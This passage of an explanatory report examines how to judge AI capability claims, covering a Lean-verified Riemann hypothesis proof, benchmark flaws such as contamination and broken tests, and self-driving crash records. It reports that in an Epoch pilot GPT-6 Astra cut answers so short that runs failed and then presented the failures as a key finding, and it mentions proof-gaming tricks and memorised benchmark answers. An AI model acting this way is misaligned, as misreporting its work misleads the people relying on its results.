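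A dishonest or overeager author can also assume the conclusion as an extra axiom, redefine a term so that the theorem becomes easy, or use Lean's placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing proof. A tool called Comparator blocks these tricks. It accepts a proof only if the statement and all the definitions behind it are identical to a trusted copy, the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and the whole proof passes a second check by the kernel. People still have to read the statement and its definitions, which may take up a page, but they can leave the proof to the machine.

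### The Riemann hypothesis in five days

Alpöge proved a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, the shared library on which most Lean projects build. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had written it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Alpöge could not have adjusted the wording to suit his proof, and other mathematicians had had more than a year to find mistakes in the statement.

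Alpöge's release on 20 November consisted of a four-page note and the Lean code, with no paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, remarked that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong. Scepticism was therefore reasonable until the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Alpöge's employer, Anthropic, had a great deal to gain from the result, but this didn't matter because the checkers needed only the code.

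On 25 November a version appeared with only 76,000 lines instead of 17 million. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions with his own computer checks, which he described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The shorter version makes the proof far easier to study, though it doesn't make the theorem any more certain. At one line a second for eight hours a day, reading the original would take about 590 days, and the new version less than three.

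On the same day, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) noted that the proof had not yet been fully explained for human readers or recognized by the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for it. Mathematicians want the explanation because a proof's ideas are often more useful than the theorem, and the institute has its own rules about publication and waiting periods. Neither gap is a reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true.

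### LK-99

Other laboratories can test a physical claim by repeating the experiment. In July 2023 Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and colleagues in South Korea posted two papers about LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. They reported that it was a superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance, at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to 127 °C. Every confirmed superconductor needs either severe cold or enormous pressure, so this would have been a major discovery in physics. Their evidence included a sharp fall in resistance near 105 °C and a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet.

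The ingredients were cheap and the recipe was public, so laboratories around the world tried it within days. Most found no superconductivity, but they might have made bad samples, so the question stayed open until researchers could explain the original results. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognised the temperature at which resistance had fallen, because the recipe also produces copper sulphide, which changes its structure at about 104 °C. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences then made one sample with a lot of copper sulphide and another with little, and only the first showed the sharp fall in resistance. A group at Peking University showed that ordinary magnetism could make a sample half-float. In mid-August researchers at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart reported that pure crystals of LK-99 were insulators.

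Lee and Kim's team had made a mistake, but because they published their recipe, others found the mistake in less than four weeks. Announcements about AI products often come with neither code nor a method that others can repeat. Without these, outsiders may need months of testing to learn as much as physicists learned about LK-99 in August 2023.

### What a theorem shows about AI's other abilities

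The Riemann proof shows that a mathematician working with an AI model could solve a problem that had been open for 167 years. How much it shows about other kinds of work depends largely on whether their results can also be checked reliably.

Suppose a system finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 1,000. With a proof checker, its users can run 3,000 attempts, discard the failures and have a 95% chance of at least one valid proof. Adamczewski and Bloom's test is a real example with a higher success rate. At $300 an attempt and a success rate of about 3%, they put the expected cost of solving one of their problems at roughly $10,000, which is cheap for an important theorem. If the first system gave legal advice and got difficult cases right equally rarely, 3,000 attempts would produce about three good answers, and the client could not tell which they were. Even a 3% success rate would be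 useless to the client for the same reason.

So the proof is good evidence of what AI can do on tasks where a machine can check the result completely, such as proving that a program meets an exact specification. It is weaker evidence for work that people have to judge, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In K-Bench, all nine models scored higher for communication than for scientific accuracy, averaging 7.33 and 6.22 out of 10, so their reports read better than the science in them deserved. The proof is also little evidence that AI can choose what to work on, because Riemann supplied the hypothesis. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to discover the right statements in his own research than to prove them.

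Luck and repetition don't explain everything, however. Across all of Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts, GPT‑6 Astra settled problem 74 six times out of six and problem 126 four times out of four. The counterexample to the unit distance conjecture came from combining fields that nobody had managed to combine for that purpose, and a system that can do this may well be good at some tasks that have no checker. But a firm deciding whether to let agents review its contracts will learn more from OverclaimBench, even though it tested slightly older models, because the agents it tested had to review files.

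## Reading a benchmark score

Many claims about AI are based on a benchmark score, and getting from the score to the claim requires several assumptions. Suppose a company reports that its model scores 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, and a headline then says AI can do 80% of a programmer's job. That follows only if the tasks resemble the job, the model had not already seen the answers, the marking was correct, and a good programmer would score about 100%. The number of attempts and any scores the company left out also matter. Researchers have examined coding benchmarks more closely than most, so there is good evidence on how each assumption can fail and how much difference it makes.

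### How SWE-bench tasks work

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of tasks based on problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a report of a problem with the pull request that resolved it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model receives the report and the code from before the fix, then writes its own change without seeing the tests used to grade it. Some of those tests failed before the human fix and passed afterwards, so they check that the problem is gone. Others passed before and after, so they check that the change has not broken anything else. The model solves the task only if its change passes every test.

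This marking takes little work and is the same for every model. But some of the original tasks were unfair, for example because the report left out something that the tests required. In 2024 OpenAI had experienced programmers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three people checking each one, and kept 500. Scores on this subset, called SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

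### Choosing the tasks

*SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) lists the sources of the 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench set. Django, a toolkit for building websites, supplied 850 and SymPy, which does algebra, supplied 386, so two projects account for more than half. The tasks are also small. In a sample of Verified tasks that METR studied, the original human fixes changed about 17 lines on average. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can make small repairs to popular Python projects, but much weaker evidence that it can design a new system or work in the big, complicated codebases for which Cherny said coding was "not solved yet".

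Benchmarks of office work have a similar limit. In one task from GDPval, the test behind OpenAI's claim of expert-level performance, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to send a client a quote. The model is given the client's request and a price list, but a real account manager would have to find the price list first, and perhaps notice that it was out of date. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to go along with economic usefulness, but they consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could take over whole jobs.

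Some benchmark designers never settle what they are trying to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of the ability they tested or did not define it.

### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test tasks or their answers, which inflates the model's score. SWE-bench is especially prone to it because its tasks and their fixes are on the public internet, where AI companies collect training data.

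To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT‑5 prompt three other models about each Verified task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out memorized answers. GPT‑5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the human fix, or exact details of it, for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task given only the task's ID number. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model had memorized, so the test proves that some answers were in the models' training data but not how much this raised their scores.

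GPT‑5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve as written. They are worth about 6 points of its score, which gives a rough idea of the gain. In one of them, the tests required a parameter name that the description never mentioned. The model's written reasoning shows it remembered that Django added this parameter in about version 4.1. That kind of memory is useful for working with Django, but it won't help with a company's private code.

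Microsoft researchers rebuilt MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, so that models would not have seen the questions in training. Signal65's *Measuring Correct Work* (2026) reports that a leading model scored 73.4% on the new version and 88.0% on the original. Signal65 attributes the whole 14.6-point gap to memorization, though some of it could come from the new questions being harder.

Newer models still recall answers. In November 2026, the security company Endor Labs removed 63 of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions from its own coding test because the model had remembered the original fix, according to its *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. A model can also look up an answer during the test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes guarding against this by cutting off network access and deleting the project's later history, which contains the human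 fix.

Private tasks are another remedy for contamination. *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports results on code that Specific Labs licensed from companies. The best agent, running on Claude Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8% of the tasks, about half the best score on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. But Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and they may be harder, so the difference doesn't measure contamination.

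### Faulty marking

By February 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the code that the description didn't specify. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

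The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the tasks that o3 often failed, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The 82 tasks it found faulty make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no model could pass those 82 without having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most 83.6%, and the leading models were close to that.

Other checks found fewer faults. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contained errors. METR had project maintainers review 31 AI fixes that had failed the tests. They found that the tests had wrongly rejected a good fix in only one of the 27 tasks covered. METR's sample was small, but it suggests that unfair tests lowered the models' scores less than OpenAI's audit implies. Contamination was the stronger reason to abandon the benchmark. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen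 in training, so it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks, and OpenAI had found less contamination in it. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents and a researcher who checked their work counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%, while human engineers counted 249, or 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, others would pass an incomplete fix, and some task descriptions were misleading or left out requirements. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

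OpenAI had a motive to find fault, because the 80.3% belonged to Claude Fable 5, made by its rival Anthropic. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reports only 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But OpenAI was also retracting its own advice, and anyone can inspect the public tasks.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, the rest can contribute at most 70 points, so a score of 80.3% includes at least 10.3 points from broken tasks. The table gives the same calculation for the two counts from the audit.

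| Share of tasks that are broken | Most points that sound tasks can supply | Fewest points from broken tasks in a score of 80.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 27.4% (AI agents and a researcher) | 72.6 | 7.7 |
| 30% (OpenAI's overall estimate) | 70 | 10.3 |
| 34.1% (engineers) | 65.9 | 14.4 |

These are minimums, because they assume that the model solved every sound task. If it solved only 90% of them, it earned 63 points from sound tasks and 17.3 from broken ones. Loose tests explain some of the points from broken tasks, since an incomplete fix can pass them. But the engineers considered loose tests the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, which leaves at least 5 of their 14.4 points unexplained. To earn those, the model must have remembered the original code or guessed what the tests required, perhaps from the surrounding code's conventions.

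Because of the broken tasks, the score could be too high or too low. If the model passed every broken task, it solved 72% of the sound ones, and if it passed as few broken tasks as possible, it solved all the sound ones. Scores rose 57 points in eight months, and broken tasks could account for at most 30 of those, so at least 27 came from sound tasks.

The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's statement that scores on SWE-bench have reached nearly 100%. If that means SWE-bench Verified, a model with that score passed most of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers thought were very difficult or impossible as written.

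### Comparing the model with people

SWE-bench has no human score, and we can't assume that a programmer would get 100% just because a programmer wrote each of the original fixes. METR tested this assumption, along with the AI fixes, in a study published in March 2026. It asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI pull requests and decide whether they would merge them. The agents ran on five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025, and 265 of their pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests. METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes without telling the maintainers which were which.

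The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had merged all of them years before. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. Even on this more generous scale, the models scored about 24 points lower than they did on the automated tests. Roughly half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests were not fit to merge. Without the adjustment, the gap would have been 35 points, so almost a third of that gap came from maintainers being strict or inconsistent with everybody.

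Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The newer Claude models failed the tests less often than the older ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.

METR warned against concluding that agents can't write code that maintainers would accept. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a reviewer's comments. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks, and later models may do better. The result is best applied only to unrevised work by models from that period. If such a model scored 60% on the benchmark, maintainers would have scored its first drafts at roughly 36%, on a scale where the human fixes get 100%.

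A poor human comparison can also flatter AI, as when Microsoft's translation system matched one professional translation and easily beat another.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results against the requirements they set for human work. In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT‑6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected or asked for changes to every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it.

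The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT‑6 Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT‑6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including the two newest, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT‑6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The index did not reflect this large difference in how well the models did work like Epoch's.

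A model can meet most of a benchmark's requirements and still finish few of its tasks. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 about 12% of the time. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes an extreme case, a test of projects that would take weeks. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the requirements but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. Two announcements could accurately describe the same test, one quoting the average share of requirements met and the other quoting the number of tasks finished.

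However, Epoch's average may understate progress. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once AI learns to do it, its scores will always make AI look unready.

### Attempts and equipment

Two scores on the same benchmark are not comparable if one is based on eight tries per problem and the other on one. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on each try. With one try per problem, it will score about 30%. If a problem counts as solved when any of eight tries succeeds, it will score about 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. The gain is usually smaller in practice, because some problems are beyond the model however often it tries.

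The software that connects a model to its tools, often called a scaffold, also affects the score. In February 2026 Epoch AI improved its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified and raised the limits on how much text a model could process. The models it retested scored significantly higher, though the models themselves had not changed.

People can easily read too much into a benchmark score, as happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard original mathematics problems. After OpenAI's o3 model scored 25% on it in late 2024, the benchmark's lead mathematician expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post from early 2025, pointed out that the smaller o3-mini had reached 20% with eight tries, and 32% with a programming tool, but was nowhere near gold-medal standard. The expectation was premature by about a year at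 most, since Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading systems had achieved gold-medal performance on Olympiad questions.

Companies may also test their newest model under better conditions than the models they compare it with. GPT‑6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning, with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. According to MindStudio, a software company, OpenAI's chart compared this score with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. The adapter may well reflect how people use the product, but some of the improvement on the chart could come from the adapter rather than the model.

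### Which scores reach the announcement

A company that tests a model on 30 benchmarks can publish only the ten best results. It can also use different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft quote Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, saying that the team behind Meta's Llama 4 models did this and that the results "were fudged a little bit". Someone who downloaded any one of those models would not have got all the advertised scores. This is one reason Willison welcomes results that don't come from the AI companies.

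Sometimes the missing fact is about the benchmark itself. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI and Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, kept the funding secret until OpenAI announced o3's score, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. This isn't evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, but anyone who read about FrontierMath before the announcement would have thought it more independent than it was.

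Competing companies can each honestly claim to lead by choosing different tests. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores on Epoch's overall index of 166 for GPT‑6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable led on the software part of the index, 167 to 164, but Astra led on at least one coding test, Terminal Bench 4.0, with 57.9% to Fable's 55.8%, so both companies could have advertised the best model for programmers.

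Researchers compare average scores in the same way when they describe a model as "state of the art". In *Position*, YongKyung Oh of the University of California, Los Angeles, examined ten public leaderboards and compared the top models on each in pairs, up to 190 pairs per leaderboard. For each pair, Oh asked whether the model with the better average also had three other properties that people tend to assume:

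- Its lead is more than a fifth of the typical variation in that lead from task to task.
- It wins on more than 60% of the tasks.
- It would still be ahead if the least convenient fifth of the tasks disappeared.

Suppose model A scores 70 on four datasets and 95 on a fifth, while model B scores 72 on all five. A's average is higher, 75 to 72, and that lead is large enough to count, but B scores higher on four of the five datasets and would have the better average without the fifth.

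The share of pairs that failed at least one of Oh's three tests ranged from 39% on a leaderboard for language models to 75% on one for time series forecasting. Failing one test is a low bar for calling a result fragile, and a different threshold would give different percentages. The more useful finding for a buyer is that on the MMLU leaderboard, which Oh examined most closely, failures were most common among the top ten models, the ones companies advertise as state of the art.

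### Why benchmarks are still useful

A benchmark with faults that make its scores unreliable often still ranks models correctly, because many faults affect every model alike. If 20% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, a model that can solve 90% of the others will score 72%, and one that can solve 60% will score 48%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks first.

In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Digital Applied (2026) relays Epoch's finding that models scored higher across the board on the new version but ranked similarly. The old scores were therefore about as useful as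 the corrected ones for choosing a model for mathematics.

Contamination is more likely to change a ranking, because one company's training data may include more of the answers than another's. Rankings are also least reliable when scores are close. A ten-point gap on a flawed benchmark is usually better evidence of a real difference than a one-point gap on a good one.

A saturated benchmark, on which the best models score nearly 100%, can no longer rank those models. Their scores are still evidence that AI can now do a kind of task it used to fail, provided the models didn't memorise the answers. Evidence from outside the benchmark can help rule that out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Since OpenAI funded the benchmark and can see part of it, that score alone would leave room for doubt. But GPT-6 Astra also settled five of Erdős's problems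 in Adamczewski and Bloom's test, and it could not have memorised those solutions because nobody had found them yet.

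## Checking whether the system works dependably: the case of self-driving cars

A benchmark with sound tasks and correct marking shows how often a system succeeds on a few hundred tasks. For many jobs, how rarely the system fails over millions of tasks matters more. Self-driving cars are the best-documented case. Companies have demonstrated them for more than fifteen years, US regulators have required crash reports since 2021, and police records show how often human drivers crash.

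### Why demonstrations miss rare failures

Suppose a company takes a journalist on a 20-mile ride in a car that makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles on average. The ride has a 98% chance of ending without a dangerous mistake, but somebody who travelled 12,000 miles a year in that car would experience about 12 of them a year. The company can give the journalist a smooth ride without cheating, because 20 miles is too short for a failure to be likely.

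Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If a task has *n* steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happens in the others, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A system that gets 99% of steps right will complete only about 37% of 100-step tasks. At 99.9% per step it completes about 90%, and at 99.99% about 99%. These figures apply only if the system never repairs a mistake. If it notices and fixes half of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, and it completes about 61% of 100-step tasks.

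A record with no failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. If the chance of failure on each trial is *F*, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*F*. So after *n* trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). After a hundred perfect trials, the failure rate could still be almost 3%.

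*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to cars. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet, then the best known, had 55 cars and had covered 1.3 million miles since 2009.

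Real cars will be involved in some deaths, so the proof requires many more miles. If a fleet's death rate were 20% below the human rate, the fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. A fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries by driving 3.9 million miles without one.

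Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars, and suggested supplementing test driving with simulations and pilot schemes. Waymo, which began as Google's project, ran something like a very large pilot. It first ran cars without drivers in part of one city, then expanded while evidence about injuries accumulated.

### What companies promised, and what was on the road

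By then, companies were already announcing dates. The table compares six of the best-known promises with what was running when each was due. Elon Musk is Tesla's chief executive, and Cruise was General Motors' self-driving company.

| Promise | Due | On public roads at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | End of 2017 | Tesla's Autopilot, which needed a driver's constant attention |
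| General Motors, November 2017: driverless taxis in large cities | 2019 | Cruise test cars with safety drivers; the company had postponed the launch |
| Musk, April 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | No Tesla robotaxis; Waymo opened a small driverless service in Phoenix |
| Ford, August 2016: a mass-produced ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Test cars with safety drivers; Ford closed the programme the next year |
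| Lyft, September 2016: most of its rides in self-driving cars | 2021 | Human drivers gave nearly all its rides |
| Musk, July 2025: robotaxis available to about half the US population | End of 2025 | Tesla robotaxis in two areas, with an employee in the car |

All of these promises failed. Waymo was too optimistic as well. In 2018 it planned to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for about a million trips a day. By 2026 it was giving a little over 500,000 paid rides a week, according to the trade group NetChoice.

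Human drivers have an injury crash about once in several hundred thousand miles. A car that made a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles could therefore perform very well in demonstrations in 2016 and still be many years from ready. Executives who extrapolated from the demonstrations probably misjudged how long it would take to remove the rare failures.

Sceptics who extrapolated from the missed dates were wrong too. The miles Waymo's cars drove in Phoenix with no human driver rose from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Waymo (2023) reported its first million driverless miles across all cities in February of that year, and the total had reached 271.3 million by June 2026.

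### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Up to June 2026, its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off were also 82% less frequent. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes involving a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

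A count of 3 is small enough for luck to matter. If we treat the human rate as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in serious crashes is about 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, of which there were about 180, it is about 79% to 85%.

The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. These are the injury crashes over the full 271.3 million miles:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
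|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of these, the other car probably hit the Waymo, and a better self-driving system can only partly prevent such crashes.

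The human figures come from police records and official mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They also gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense areas have more crashes. They raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. This last adjustment favors Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would still be 74%.

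Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two cars to the human total, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds only one car to Waymo's. Police-reported crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing human crashes by human miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

Outsiders should check companies' studies of their own products. Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They read the crash reports that operators had filed with the federal government for 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Only 22% of the 736 incidents met or might have met that standard. Comparing the raw reports with police records of crashes by human drivers therefore makes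 self-driving cars look several times worse than they are. In about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that people might have reported to the police.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Crashes with a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Another car hit it from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
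| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The overall result is clear, since the interval stays far below 1. The results for pedestrians and cyclists are uncertain, because with only one or three crashes, Waymo could be much better or somewhat worse than people. Waymo's larger and later dataset suggests it is much better, but it uses Waymo's own comparison.

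The choice of comparison makes the clearest difference in San Francisco. Waymo puts human drivers' rate of injury crashes there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, without weighting it towards the streets where Waymo drives, and didn't adjust for unreported crashes. They also counted fewer injury crashes for Waymo, and found a reduction of 76%, compared with Waymo's 90%. Even if Waymo's own figure of 0.67 for its cars is compared with the lower human rate of 1.27, Waymo's rate is 47% lower. The size of the reduction is uncertain, but Waymo's rate seems to be lower under any reasonable comparison.

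### Objections to the record

The average human driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody records the number of miles that sober, attentive people drive. The age of cars is easier to account for. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% less frequent than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% less frequent than for the newest ones. The reinsurer Swiss Re led the study with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

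Driverless cars also travel empty between passengers, so there are fewer people in them who could be injured. Of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty Waymo. This explains part of the reduction in injuries, but crashes that set off an airbag also fell, by 82%, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the seat.

Quartz (2026) relayed two limits that analysts pointed out: the cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped beforehand, and catastrophic crashes are rare. The first limit doesn't make the comparison with human drivers unfair, because that comparison covers similar streets, but it does mean the record shows little about snow, which Waymo's five areas hardly ever get, or about freeways, which the comparison leaves out.

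The second, more serious limit is that Waymo hasn't driven far enough to compare death rates, as the company accepts. None of the crashes Teoh and colleagues studied was fatal, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance. Cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo must have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in July 2026, but that figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles waiting at a light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo was not to blame, but the crash counts in a comparison that ignores fault. One death raises the 3 in the rule of three to about 4.7, and the distance needed to about 435 million miles. Waymo's low rate of serious injuries makes a low death rate likely,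 but serious injury is a surrogate outcome for death.

A ride can also go badly without a crash. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026), who both used to work on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, distinguish between preventing crashes and keeping riders safe. A human driver can help a passenger who falls ill, for example. Crash statistics don't measure this kind of safety, so it needs separate evidence.

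Finally, robotaxis could add traffic. Waymo argues that overall driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel the safety benefit. This understates its case for trips that people would otherwise have made by car, because at an 82% lower injury rate, each human-driven mile would have to be replaced by more than five robotaxi miles. But if a passenger would otherwise have taken the train, every robotaxi mile adds some risk. The effect on injuries therefore depends on how people would have travelled, which the crash rate doesn't measure.

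### Who drives without a person at the end of 2026

Waymo gives driverless rides in 11 US cities. Tesla started in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and a supervisor in each. Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July 2026 and more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 2 December it announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that Tesla hadn't made clear whether this included supervised driving. An unofficial tracker counted more than 1,300 cars in Tesla's fleet, some of them Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The Cybercab runs in Austin and Dallas and will start in Miami on 10 December.

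Tesla is growing quickly, but some of its milestones are narrower than they sound. In October Musk declared victory over Waymo after Tesla drove more miles in Austin for one week, although Waymo was still driving seven times as many miles nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Tesla also enlarged its service area in Houston, where it had only 34 cars (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*). Its latest dated promise is that customers may be able to buy a Cybercab by the end of the year. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, expects they won't be able to use it, so Tesla could keep the promise without any customer owning a car that drives itself.

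Even if Tesla's first million miles had included no injury crashes, the rule of three means the true rate could have been as high as 3 per million miles. The human rate is between 1.5 and 3.8, depending on the comparison, so a first million miles can prove little. Ten million unsupervised miles without an injury crash would be convincing evidence on injuries. However, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reported in July that only Waymo was volunteering the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all driverless operators, but that mix can't show how often a company's cars crash.

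Other companies run cars without drivers, including Amazon's Zoox in the United States and Baidu in China. Waymo's record is not evidence that these companies' cars are safe. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared companies in San Francisco and found that Waymo crashed less often than the human benchmark, while Cruise crashed significantly more often, so a single judgment about self-driving cars would have been wrong about one of them.

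### What to ask about any system

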